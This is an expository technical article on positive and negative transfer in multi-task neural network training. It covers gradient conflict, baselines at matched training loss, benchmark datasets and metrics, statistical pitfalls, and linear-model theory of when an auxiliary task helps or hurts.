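# Positive and negative transfer in multi-task training on images and language, and how to compare models at the same training loss

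## Training one network on several tasks, and what transfer means

Multi-task learning means training one model, now usually a neural network, on several tasks at once. For example, a single network might learn from face photographs to tell whether a person wears glasses, whether their hair is grey and whether the picture is blurry, using most of its parameters for all three tasks. Compared with training a separate network for each task, joint training improves results on some tasks and worsens them on others, often within the same network. Researchers call these effects positive and negative transfer. Their causes remain unsettled, partly because jointly and separately trained networks usually finish training in different states, which makes their final scores hard to compare.

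### How a network learns from examples

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In supervised learning, the training data are inputs paired with correct answers, such as photographs with labels. A loss function scores each output, and lower scores are better. For classification, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 for a confident mistake that leaves only 0.01 for the correct label. The training loss is the average loss over the training examples. A task here is a dataset with its own labels, loss function and measure of success.

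Training lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Moving all the parameters a short way against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\eta$ for the step size, one step is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta).$$

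In practice, the optimiser, the procedure that takes these steps, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so every step is somewhat noisy. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters.

A network has to work on inputs outside its training data, so a low training loss is not enough. Experimenters therefore hold back a test set and measure test accuracy, the share of its examples that the network classifies correctly. At first, training loss and test accuracy improve together. Later the network may over-fit, which means that it fits peculiarities of the training examples and test accuracy declines while training loss keeps falling. A network under-fits when training ends before both measures have stopped improving. Experimenters commonly guard against over-fitting with early stopping, in which they track accuracy on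 another held-back portion of the data, the validation set, and keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy.

### The shared encoder and the weighted sum of losses

Most multi-task networks have a shared encoder and a small output layer, called a head, for each task. The encoder turns the input into a list of numbers called the representation, and each head turns that representation into an answer for its task. For example, *One Model, Many Skills* (2026) attaches one head per task to a pretrained encoder for analysing computer code, and *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals* (2025) puts four heads on one network to predict a person's age, gender, income and number of children.

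Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, write the training objective for $K$ tasks as

$$L(\theta, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, L_k(\theta, \phi_k),$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the parameters of the encoder, $\phi_k$ for those of head $k$, and $L_k$ for the training loss of task $k$. The weights $w_k$ set how much each task counts. With every weight at 1 this is the plain sum of losses, which Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, call unitary scalarisation. Each head receives a gradient from its own task only. The encoder receives the weighted sum of all the task gradients, and any influence of one task on another has to pass through that sum.

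In transfer learning, as *Sharing-to-learn and learning-to-share* (Upadhyay, Phlypo and colleagues, 2021) describes it, a network first learns a source task and then applies what it learned to a target task. The later task cannot help the earlier one, as it can in joint training.

### Transfer as a difference from a single-task baseline

Let $E_k$ be the test performance on task $k$, on a scale where higher is better. Transfer, in the definition that Mueller and colleagues use, is

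$$\text{transfer}_k = E_k(\text{multi-task}) - E_k(\text{single-task}).$$

The second term is the single-task baseline, the score of a network of the same kind trained on task $k$ alone. A positive difference is positive transfer and a negative one is negative transfer. Each task has its own transfer value, so it makes little sense to ask whether joint training "works" for a network as a whole.

The same joint model can show positive transfer on one task and negative transfer on another. *Teacher-guided multi-task learning for integrated plasma monitoring on EAST* (2026) compares joint and separate models on four tasks in monitoring the hot gas, or plasma, inside a fusion device. It scores them by AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. All ten of the best conventional joint models scored below the single-task baseline of 0.9708 on disruption prediction and above the baseline of 0.9909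 on identifying the plasma's confinement mode. With a teacher-guided form of joint training, all ten of the best models beat the baseline on all four tasks. The negative transfer on disruption prediction therefore depended on the training method, not only on the set of tasks.

Whether joint training appears to help or hurt can depend on the baseline. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model (that is, trained an existing model further) on a mixture of mathematics, science, logic and coding problems. Its accuracy on science questions rose 4.0 points, from 34.9% to 38.9%, but the same model fine-tuned on science alone reached 43.5%. Transfer, as defined above, is measured against the single-task model, so transfer to science was negative, at −4.6 points. On the other three domains, the model trained on the mixture scored within about a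 point of the single-task models, well inside the reported margins of error.

### Why a second task might help

Researchers built networks with several outputs before they had the idea of transfer between tasks. NETtalk, a 1980s program that learned to pronounce English text, used one network for both phonemes and stress because the speech synthesiser needed both. The computer scientist Rich Caruana turned this arrangement into a method in *Multitask Learning* (1993), which proposed collecting extra training signals from related tasks as a practical substitute for building expert knowledge into a learning system by hand.

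Caruana's follow-up for the 1994 NIPS conference, *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation*, explains how the extra signals could act. The simplest mechanism is that they supply more data about features that both tasks need. In the paper's example, A and F are yes-or-no features of the input, and F is hard to compute. One task has the answer "A or F", and the other has "not-A or F". When A is true, the first answer is yes regardless of F, so only the second task gives information about F. When A is false, only the first task does. A network trained on both tasks therefore gets information about F from every example, although the number of examples is unchanged. If the labels are noisy, having two sets of labels that depend on F also lets the network average out some of the noise.

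Baxter quantified this benefit in *Learning Model Bias*, written in the same decade and put online in 2019. For $n$ tasks known to share an internal representation, the number of examples needed per task scales like $a + b/n$, so it falls from the order of $a + b$ for a single task towards $a$ as tasks are added. The condition matters because in most applications nobody knows beforehand how much of a representation the tasks share.

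A second task also constrains what the network learns. Many settings of the parameters may fit one task's training data equally well, but fewer will fit the data for two tasks. Caruana built artificial problems in which one task had two good solutions, A and B, and another had A and C. Networks trained on both tasks usually learned the shared solution, A, even though they had enough capacity to solve the tasks separately. He acknowledged that it was a conjecture that shared solutions also do better on new inputs in real problems.

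The experiments in *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) were small by present standards. Caruana trained a network to steer along a simulated road while also predicting eight other things, such as the position of the road's edges. Its steering error was 0.058, compared with 0.069 for the best of four sizes of single-task network. When he randomly shuffled the extra labels among the training examples, which removed only their connection to the input, performance fell back to roughly the single-task level. The gain had therefore come from the information in the labels, not from having extra outputs or from the noise they add to training.

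Even then the results were mixed. When Caruana trained a network to predict what a robot would sense at several distances ahead, joint training cut the error at 8 metres from 0.183 to 0.165 but raised it slightly at 1 metre, from 0.074 to 0.076. The rise was not statistically significant, but he suspected that joint training improved performance on hard tasks while making it somewhat worse on easy ones.

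### Why a second task might hurt

One explanation of negative transfer is that tasks compete for capacity. An encoder of a given size can compute only so many features, so tasks that need different features leave less room for each other. Caruana found that joint training often did worse when the shared layer was much smaller than the single-task layers combined. *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026) also lists insufficient shared capacity as a cause, alongside poorly aligned objectives.

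Unequal loss sizes are another possible cause of negative transfer. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, Kurin and colleagues report that the loss for estimating depth is roughly a tenth of the loss for labelling the objects in the image. When the losses are simply added, the larger one can dominate the encoder's gradient and leave the task with the smaller loss under-trained. This doesn't always happen, because the gradient depends on how steeply a loss changes with the encoder's weights, and a large loss can be nearly flat.

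Then there is gradient conflict, a disagreement between tasks about the direction or size of the parameter change. For direction, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, which is the same as a negative inner product. Take an encoder with only two parameters and these task gradients:

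$$g_1 = (3, 1), \qquad g_2 = (-2, 1).$$

The gradients $g_1 = (3, 1)$ and $g_2 = (-2, 1)$ conflict, since their inner product is $3 \times (-2) + 1 \times 1 = -5$ and their cosine is about $-0.71$. Decreasing the first parameter lowers task 1's loss but raises task 2's, while decreasing the second lowers both. The sum of the two losses has gradient $g_1 + g_2 = (1, 2)$. A small step of $-\eta(1, 2)$ changes each task's loss by approximately $-\eta$ times the inner product of that task's gradient with $(1, 2)$. Task 1's loss therefore falls by about $5\eta$, half of the $10\eta$ it would fall after a step of $-\eta g_1$. Task 2's loss does not change to first order.

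Doubling task 1's loss would double its gradient to $(6, 2)$. The angle between the two gradients would stay the same, but their sum would become $(4, 3)$. Task 1's loss would then fall by $30\eta$, and task 2's loss would rise by $5\eta$. When two gradients conflict in direction, a difference in their sizes can therefore make the update increase one task's loss.

The total loss still falls in both cases, by $5\eta$ and $25\eta$. Yu and colleagues note that conflict is not harmful on its own, since following the average gradient is the correct way to lower the combined loss. They expect harm when conflict coincides with a large difference in gradient size and with high curvature, meaning that the slope changes quickly along the step. The small-step arithmetic above then overstates one task's gain and understates the other's loss. The arithmetic also covers only training loss at a single step,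 so it does not directly measure test accuracy at the end of training, which is where transfer is defined. Gradient conflict has still motivated many specialised multi-task optimisers, which reweight or alter the task gradients.

### Two meanings of "generalisation gap"

Work on transfer uses the term "generalisation gap", which has two meanings. The more common one is the difference between a single model's performance on its training data and on unseen data, as in *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* (Johnson and Zhang, 2023). "Train-test gap" is a clearer name for this difference.

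The other meaning compares two training runs. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained identical networks with small and with large batches. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, their deeper network reached 99.1% training accuracy and 63.1% test accuracy with small batches. With large batches, it reached 99.6% and 57.8%. Keskar and colleagues use "generalisation gap" to mean the 5.3-point difference between the two test accuracies, and explicitly not the train-test gaps of about 36 and 42 points. The difference is puzzling because both runs fit the training data almost perfectly.

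Mueller and colleagues take the term from this line of work and apply it to multi-task and single-task runs at comparable training loss. A less ambiguous name is the gap at matched training loss, which is the difference in test performance between two runs at checkpoints with the same training loss on the task. A model with a large train-test gap can still have the same test performance as another model at matched training loss.

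*Train longer, generalize better* (2017) revisited the large-batch gap. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), the paper found that the gap came from the smaller number of parameter updates in large-batch runs, and that adjusting this number eliminated it. Keskar and colleagues' comparison therefore depended on the training schedule, even though they had trained until the loss stopped improving.

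### Why final accuracy has more than one possible source

Multi-task and single-task runs usually stop at different training losses. Mueller and colleagues trained both with the same optimiser for the same number of steps, and the multi-task runs still generally ended at a higher training loss on the task. A lower final test accuracy might then mean only that the joint network needed more training. The difference in training loss can also favour the joint network, which may score higher than an over-fitted single-task network only because it fits the training data less closely.

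The choice of checkpoint also makes transfer harder to judge, because tasks in one network reach their best scores at different points in training. Caruana warned in 1997 that joint training often looks harmful when early stopping is done badly, and advised saving a separate snapshot at each task's peak. *Probabilistic Hyper-Graphs using Multiple Randomly Masked Autoencoders for Semi-supervised Multi-modal Multi-task Learning* (2025) describes a network whose three tasks peak at different epochs, each at the expense of the other two, and uses three checkpoints as a result. The paper calls this pattern negative transfer, but it is evidence of a trade-off between tasks. Showing negative transfer, as defined above, would require a comparison with single-task baselines.

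The same final scores can have different causes, as an invented example shows. Suppose a single-task network finishes with a training loss of 0.01 and 80% test accuracy, while a multi-task network finishes with a loss of 0.10 on the same task and 76% accuracy. Transfer is $-4$ points. If the single-task network also scored 76% when its loss was 0.10, there is no gap at equal training loss, and the deficit is associated with the multi-task network fitting the training data less closely. If the single-task network already scored 80% at that loss, the full 4-point gap remains, and the multi-task network generalizes less well. If it scored only 73%, the multi-task network was 3 points ahead at equal loss but finished behind because its training loss stopped falling too soon. More training or a larger encoder might fix the deficit in the first and third cases, but probably wouldn't in the second.

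## How transfer is scored on CIFAR-100, CelebA and GLUE

CIFAR-100 was originally a single problem of classifying 32×32-pixel photographs into 100 classes. The classes fall into 20 superclasses of five, and multi-task researchers turn each superclass into a separate task. In the aquatic mammals task, for example, the network chooses between beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale. Some superclasses contain classes that are only loosely related, such as the vehicle superclass that includes both lawn-mowers and rockets.

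Papers disagree on how much data this leaves per task. The dataset's official page, Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, gives 500 training and 100 test images per class, so a five-class task has 2,500 training and 500 test images. Mueller and colleagues give about 2,500 training images per task in their main text but 5,000 in an appendix. The appendix figure can't be right for the published dataset, because five classes have only 3,000 images. Scores on these tasks can't be compared with scores on the original 100-class problem, because random guessing is right 20% of the time with five classes and 1% with 100.

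CelebA consists of celebrity photographs, each with yes-or-no labels for the same forty attributes, and each attribute becomes a task. Some attributes, such as eyeglasses, are easy to see, while others, such as "attractive", are matters of opinion. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, reached 99% accuracy on eyeglasses but 66% on oval faces. They split the images by person, so nobody appears in both the training and test sets. The catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists 162,770 training, 19,867 validation and 19,962 test images.

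GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a collection of nine existing English datasets. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) deliberately included several small ones to reward models that share knowledge between tasks. Higher scores are better on all GLUE metrics.

| Task | What the network decides | Training examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,551 | Matthews correlation |
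| SST-2 | whether a film-review sentence is positive | 67,349 | accuracy |
| MRPC | whether two news sentences mean the same | 3,700 | accuracy, F1 |
| QQP | whether two Quora questions mean the same | 364,000 | accuracy, F1 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | 5,749 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
| MNLI | whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | 393,000 | accuracy |
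| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | 105,000 | accuracy |
| RTE | whether one text implies another | 2,500 | accuracy |
| WNLI | whether a sentence still follows after a noun replaces its pronoun | 634 | accuracy |

Sources give different sizes for STS-B. Wang and colleagues report 7,000 training examples, while TensorFlow lists 5,749 for training and 1,500 for validation. The 7,000 probably includes both sets, which total 7,249. Hugging Face's *nyu-mll/glue* page shows 795,000 rows for QQP, but 391,000 of them are test pairs. Many studies leave out WNLI. Mueller and colleagues, for example, use only the other eight tasks. Wang and colleagues found that no model they tested on WNLI beat the 65.1% scored by always giving the more common answer, and they entered that figure for every model.

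Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, is usually used for two tasks. Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel to a class such as road or vehicle, and depth estimation predicts each pixel's depth. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, labelled 5,000 images in detail and split them into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. They labelled another 20,000 in less detail. Mueller and colleagues give 60,000 images in their main text, but their appendix gives the same split as Cordts and colleagues. Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, describe the common version with seven classes and a harder one with 19 classes and a third task, separating individual objects, so two papers may report "Cityscapes" results for different problems.

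### New labels or new inputs

All forty CelebA tasks use the same 162,770 training photographs. Training a network on all forty attributes, rather than only on eyeglasses, therefore adds 39 labels per photograph but no new images. The two usual Cityscapes tasks also share their images.

Each CIFAR-100 task has its own images, and each GLUE task has its own sentences. The single-task network for aquatic mammals trains on 2,500 photographs, while the encoder of a network trained on all 20 CIFAR-100 tasks learns from 50,000. If joint training improves performance on aquatic mammals, the encoder may have learned something useful from distinguishing maples from oaks, or it may have benefited simply from seeing more photographs. The final scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

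Mueller and colleagues built a small test case called FashionMTL from FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The target task uses 25,000 of the training images, and the auxiliary task uses another 25,000, with either correct or shuffled labels. Both versions of the auxiliary task use the same images, so any difference between the two results has to come from the labels. The researchers expected positive transfer from the correct labels and negative transfer from the shuffled ones, which makes FashionMTL useful for checking a method of measuring transfer.

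Whether tasks share inputs also affects how much training each task gets in a given number of steps. On CelebA, each photograph gives a loss for all forty attributes, so joint and single-task networks with equal batch sizes and equal steps train on the same number of eyeglasses labels. On GLUE, Wang and colleagues drew one task for each update, with a probability proportional to its number of training examples. With the sizes they list, about 80% of updates go to MNLI and QQP, and roughly one in 380 goes to RTE. A single-task RTE network trained for the same number of steps would get about 380 times as many RTE updates.

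Sampling in this way also sets the task weights. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* that if the share of training examples drawn from task $k$ is $w_k$, the expected loss is $\sum_k w_k L_k$. A study that samples GLUE tasks by size therefore optimizes a different objective from one that samples them equally, even if both give each task's loss a nominal weight of 1.

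### What the metrics measure

Papers usually report accuracy on CIFAR-100, while many report CelebA results as the error rate (100% minus accuracy), averaged over the forty attributes. Accuracy is not very informative when one answer is much more common than the other. If 2% of people in a set of photographs are bald, a network that always answers "no" is 98% accurate.

F1 is meant for such unbalanced cases. With $TP$ for true positives (correct "yes" answers), $FP$ for false positives and $FN$ for false negatives,

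$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

F1 ignores correct "no" answers, so it helps when "yes" is rare but not when "yes" is common. In MRPC, 68% of the sentence pairs have the same meaning, so always answering "yes" gives an accuracy of 68% and an F1 of about 81%. The simplest single-task network of Wang and colleagues had an accuracy of 69.3% and an F1 of 79.4%, about the same as always answering "yes".

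Matthews correlation, the metric for CoLA, combines the counts of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. It runs from −1 to 1, and uninformed guessing scores 0. For STS-B, Pearson correlation measures how closely the predicted similarity scores follow a straight-line relation to the human ones, while Spearman correlation compares only how the two sets of scores rank the sentence pairs. Papers often multiply these correlations by 100 to report them alongside percentages.

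Segmentation has its own measure, intersection over union, which Cordts and colleagues define for each class as

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN},$$

where the counts are now pixels over the whole test set. The reported score is the mean over classes. Depth estimation uses an error, the average distance between predicted and true values, so a lower number is better. Subtracting the single-task score from the multi-task score then gives a negative number for an improvement, and the sign has to be reversed before the result counts as transfer.

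### How averages hide losses

Forty transfer values are hard to take in, so most papers report an average. GLUE's leaderboard averages the metrics within each task and then averages the nine task scores. To compare joint training with single-task baselines when the metrics have different units, many papers use the average relative gain. Gama and Grassi define it, in slightly different notation, as

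$$\Delta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{j=1}^{n_k}(-1)^{l_{kj}}\,\frac{M^{\text{multi}}_{kj}-M^{\text{single}}_{kj}}{M^{\text{single}}_{kj}}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of tasks, $n_k$ is the number of metrics for task $k$, and $M_{kj}$ is the score on metric $j$ of that task. The exponent $l_{kj}$ is 1 if lower is better and 0 otherwise, which reverses the sign for errors. The inner sum averages over each task's metrics, so tasks with more metrics don't count for more.

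In the following invented example, a network learns three tasks, one of which has two metrics.

| Task | Metric | Alone | Joint | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | accuracy (higher is better) | 80% | 76% | −5% |
| Depth | absolute error (lower is better) | 0.020 | 0.016 | +20% |
| Depth | relative error (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.24 | +4% |
| Similarity | Spearman correlation (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.51 | +2% |

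The depth task gains $(20 + 4)/2 = 12\%$, so the average relative gain is

$$\Delta = \frac{-5 + 12 + 2}{3} = +3\%.$$

The average is positive, but the classifier's accuracy is 4 points lower than if it had been trained alone.

A model's GLUE average can rise while its scores on some tasks fall. Wang and colleagues' best model used word representations from ELMo, an earlier language model, and attention between paired sentences. Joint training raised its GLUE average from 66.5 to 70.0, but its CoLA score fell from 35.0 to 33.6, its accuracy on QQP from 86.5% to 84.3%, and its accuracy on MNLI's main test from 76.9% to 74.1%. STS-B alone, where Pearson correlation rose from 55.5 to 74.2, accounted for about 2.1 points of the 3.5-point increase in the average.

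Relative gains also depend on whether the score is written as accuracy or error. A rise in accuracy from 90% to 91% is a relative gain of 1.1%, but the same change written as a fall in error from 10% to 9% is a gain of 10%. Small baselines similarly exaggerate relative changes. In the simplest model of Wang and colleagues, joint training lowered CoLA by 4.1 points from a baseline of 15.7, a relative loss of 26%, and SST-2 by 3.1 points from a baseline of 85.9, a relative loss of 3.6%.

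Gama and Grassi also report a mean rank. They rank the training methods on each metric and average the ranks, again within each task first and then across tasks. This prevents a large improvement on one task from dominating the average, but it discards the size of the differences between methods, and adding or removing a method can change the result. Any average also involves a judgement about which tasks matter. Xin and colleagues found that the ranking of three specialised optimisers for translation changed when they altered the weight on Chinese relative to French. Reporting each task's score next to its baseline avoids all of these problems, and it is the only way to be certain that negative transfer on a single task is visible.

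### Four comparisons

You can't tell from an average over all tasks which auxiliary task helped or hurt. To find out, Millinghoffer, Formanek and colleagues (2025) trained networks on four kinds of task set in *BandiK*. They used 22 drug tasks, in each of which the network predicts whether a compound binds strongly to a given protein, but the design suits images and text equally well.

| Training set | Compare it with | Question |
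|---|---|---|
| Target task alone | (this is the baseline) | How well does the task do without help? |
| Target and one auxiliary task | target alone | Does this auxiliary task help by itself? |
| All tasks | target alone | Does the target gain from the whole collection? |
| All tasks except one auxiliary task | all tasks | Does the target do better or worse without that task? |

Pairwise and leave-one-out comparisons can lead to different conclusions about the same auxiliary task. If two auxiliary tasks teach the encoder the same useful feature, each helps the target when the two are trained together, but removing either one from the full set changes nothing because the encoder still learns the feature from the other. If a small encoder has room for the features of two tasks but not of twenty, every pair may show positive transfer while training on all tasks shows negative transfer.

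Making all four comparisons for $K$ tasks requires training on $K$ single tasks, $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, $K$ leave-one-out sets and the full set. Each pair needs only one network, which gives a transfer value for both tasks. This comes to 276 set-ups for Millinghoffer and colleagues' 22 tasks, and would come to 45 for eight GLUE tasks, 231 for CIFAR-100 and 861 for CelebA, before any tuning or repetition. Much of the work on choosing task groups is an attempt to avoid this many training runs.

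### What a fair baseline needs

Transfer is the difference between the joint-training score and the single-task score, so a badly trained single-task baseline can produce positive transfer as easily as a good auxiliary task can. Wang and colleagues used the same settings for single-task and joint training and did not tune them for each task, but settings that suit nine tasks together may not suit one of them alone. The single-task version of their best model had a Pearson correlation of 55.5 on STS-B, compared with 66.0 for their simplest single-task network, which had no attention or ELMo. Measured against the simpler network, the gain on STS-B would have been less than half as large.

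Equal tuning means running the same hyperparameter search for both sides of the comparison and using the best settings found for each. Mueller and colleagues tried a range of learning rates (the step size $\eta$) and batch sizes from 4 to 256, then selected settings by validation score. The search has to be reasonably fine, since Xin and colleagues found that a coarse choice of learning rates changed results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed.

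Training length and data should also match, and it helps to state what is held equal. Networks trained for the same number of steps can process very different numbers of target-task examples, as on GLUE, so a careful study also reports that number for each network. Both networks should use the same training, validation and test examples for the target task. Otherwise the joint network might do better only because it had more labelled target examples.

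It is reasonable to match the single-task networks to the joint network in either encoder size or total parameters. Matching encoder size tests whether the other tasks help, but forty separate CelebA networks then have almost forty times as many parameters in total as the joint network. Someone with a fixed amount of memory would instead match total parameters, which makes each of the forty networks much smaller. The joint network might win that comparison even if matching encoder size shows negative transfer on every task.

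The reported scores should come from test data that was not used to choose settings or checkpoints. Validation scores are noisy, so the highest of many tends to be too high. Xin and colleagues suspect that some published CelebA results are validation scores. On Cityscapes, where the test labels are private, they set aside 595 of the 2,975 training images for tuning and used the official validation set as their test set. Gama and Grassi trained once with each combination of settings, picked the one with the best validation score, trained with it at least twice more and reported test results.

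Each set-up needs repeated runs because the random seed, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the examples, changes the final score. Mueller and colleagues used three seeds for each set-up. With three runs on each side, a standard two-sided t-test at the 5% level finds a difference significant only if it exceeds about 2.3 times the standard deviation between seeds. More runs don't remove the uncertainty from a small test set. At 80% accuracy, 500 test images give a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a 1-point transfer on one CIFAR-100 task could easily be chance. At 90% accuracy on CelebA's 19,962 test images, the standard error is about 0.2 points. Both networks are tested on the same examples, so a paired comparison can be somewhat more precise than these figures suggest.

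A study also needs a criterion for which differences count as real. Millinghoffer and colleagues repeated each set-up on 500 random divisions of their data and applied a t-test at the 5% level. As an alternative, they used a Friedman test to check whether any of a task's 44 set-ups differed, followed by a Nemenyi test to find which ones did. The 500 divisions reuse the same compounds, so their results are not independent, and an ordinary t-test on them can make a very small difference look certain. Running many tests also produces false positives. Forty CelebA tasks have 1,560 ordered pairs of target and auxiliary task, and if no attribute had an effect on another, a 5% threshold would still mark about 78 of those pairs as transfer.

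## What theory says about when tasks help or hurt each other

Exact results about transfer exist only for models far simpler than a modern image or language network. Most are linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the input features. Researchers can calculate what such a model learns with and without a second task, then compare the errors. The comparison reveals conditions that are enough to produce positive or negative transfer, but deep networks may also behave in ways that linear models can't.

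### The capacity of the shared module

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, study $k$ regression tasks, each of which predicts a number from $d$ input features. A shared module $B$, a matrix with $d$ rows and $r$ columns, turns the features into $r$ numbers. The head $A_i$ combines those numbers into a prediction for task $i$. With inputs $X_i$ and labels $y_i$, training minimises

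$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|X_iBA_i-y_i\|^2.$$

The width $r$ is the module's capacity. A single task needs only one column, because $BA_i$ is a list of $d$ weights. If two separately trained models would learn the weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, a module of width 2 can hold $\theta_1$ in one column and $\theta_2$ in the other, and the heads $A_1=(1,0)$ and $A_2=(0,1)$ select the right column for each task. Both tasks then have the lowest training loss they could reach alone, so no other solution has a lower total. This joint model makes the same predictions as the two separate models, so there is neither interference nor transfer. The construction works for $k$ tasks whenever $r \ge k$, and it extends to networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero.

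A narrower shared module always raises training loss, because it can't fit every task as well as separate models can. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the tasks' best weight vectors are at right angles to each other, and each task alone has zero training error. A joint model of width $r$ trained on $k$ such tasks has a total squared error of $k-r$, so five tasks sharing a module of width three have a total error of 2. Sharing can still lower test error if the separate models would have overfitted.

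For large networks, the absence of transfer is less certain. Wu and colleagues prove only that an optimum without transfer exists. *Expectation Error Bounds for Transfer Learning* (Liu, Jung and colleagues, 2026) restates a stronger version, in which every optimum is without transfer, but it applies to linear networks with more examples than features. Deep networks often have more parameters than training examples, so many solutions fit the data equally well, and the training procedure determines which one the network reaches. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (2023) shows that joint training favours solutions that reuse features across tasks in simple linear networks and in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. This agrees with Caruana's finding that joint networks usually learned a shared solution even when they had room for separate ones.

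Wu and colleagues also varied the width of an LSTM, a type of network for processing text, on six sentence-classification tasks. The best joint network had a width of 100, while the best widths for six separate networks added up to 1,205. Average accuracy was 85.1% for the joint network and 82.6% for the separate ones, although accuracy at classifying questions by type fell from 85.7% to 78.7%. The averages may exaggerate the benefit of joint training. One dataset is an extension of another, and the researchers split the data at random, so the joint network may have trained on some of its test sentences.

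*Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) describes the competition for capacity in terms of information. Tasks can use the same bits if their labels are correlated. Weakly related tasks can't, and the paper argues that this makes negative transfer unavoidable. That conclusion depends on capacity being fixed. For LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a pretrained network, the paper recommends larger or separate matrices when tasks have little in common.

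### Bias and variance in a two-task regression

The trade-off is easiest to calculate when two regression tasks have the same inputs and must share one list of weights. Liu and colleagues derive the exact expected test error for this case, assuming Gaussian inputs, labels that are a linear function of the inputs plus independent Gaussian noise, and $N > d+1$ examples.

Trained alone, the target task has an expected test error of

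$$\sigma^2\frac{d}{N-d-1}$$

above the unavoidable label noise $\sigma^2$. This excess is entirely variance: the learned weights are right on average but differ from one training set to the next. If the auxiliary task has equally noisy labels and the training objective is the plain sum of losses, the joint solution is the average of the two single-task solutions. Averaging halves the variance. It also centres the learned weights halfway between the two tasks' true weights, which introduces a bias. The excess test error becomes

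$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\cdot\frac{d}{N-d-1}+\frac{D^2}{4},$$

where $D^2$ is the average squared difference between the predictions of the two sets of true weights. The auxiliary task therefore helps exactly when

$$D^2<2\sigma^2\frac{d}{N-d-1}.$$

The following invented example has 10 features and a noise variance of 1. The close auxiliary task has $D^2=0.2$ and the distant one has $D^2=2$.

| Examples | Excess error alone | With the close task | With the distant task |
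|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75 |
| 111 | 0.10 | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 | 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55 |
| 211 | 0.05 | 0.025 + 0.05 = 0.075 | 0.025 + 0.50 = 0.525 |

The close task cuts the excess error from 0.50 to 0.30 with 31 examples, but raises it from 0.05 to 0.075 with 211. This is because the additional data removes most of the variance but leaves the bias as large as before.

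Training loss doesn't explain the improvement at 31 examples, because the single-task solution has the lowest possible training loss on the target task and sharing weights can only raise it. With the close task, the expected squared error on the training examples rises from 0.68 to 0.89, while the error on new examples, including label noise, falls from 1.50 to 1.30.

The harm in the table also depends on giving both tasks equal weight. If the target has weight 1 and the auxiliary task has weight $\lambda$, the best choice for equally noisy tasks is

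$$\lambda^*=\frac{v}{v+D^2},\qquad v=\sigma^2\frac{d}{N-d-1}.$$

For the distant task with 31 examples, $\lambda^*$ is 0.2, which reduces the excess error from 0.75 to 0.42, below the single-task model's 0.50. In this regression, a small enough positive weight always helps, so negative transfer results from weighting the auxiliary task too heavily. In practice $D^2$ and $\sigma^2$ are unknown, but Liu and colleagues prove that weights computed from estimates of them approach the best weights as the dataset grows.

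Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, allow the two tasks to have different inputs and different amounts of data. They use a linear network with a shared module of width 1 and study its test error as the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. Each task's true weights are a common vector plus a random difference, so that the expected squared distance between the two sets of weights is $2\mu^2$. With $p$ features, $n_2$ target examples and the same input distribution for both tasks, there are three possibilities:

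- If $\mu^2 \le \dfrac{\sigma^2p}{2(n_2-p)}$, the auxiliary task helps regardless of how many examples it has.
- If $\mu^2 \ge \dfrac{\sigma^2n_2}{2(n_2-p)}$, it hurts regardless of how many examples it has.
- Between these values, it helps only if its dataset is below a certain size.

The limit in the middle range exists because a larger auxiliary dataset pulls the shared weights further towards the auxiliary task. With 100 features, 300 target examples and $\sigma=0.5$, the two thresholds are at $\mu=0.25$ and $\mu=0.43$. Simulations with these settings showed positive transfer at every auxiliary dataset size for $\mu=0.2$, only at smaller sizes for 0.3 and 0.35, and at no size for 0.45. Raising the number of target examples to 1,100 would lower the thresholds to about 0.11 and 0.37, so an auxiliary task at $\mu=0.2$ would help only up to a certain dataset size.

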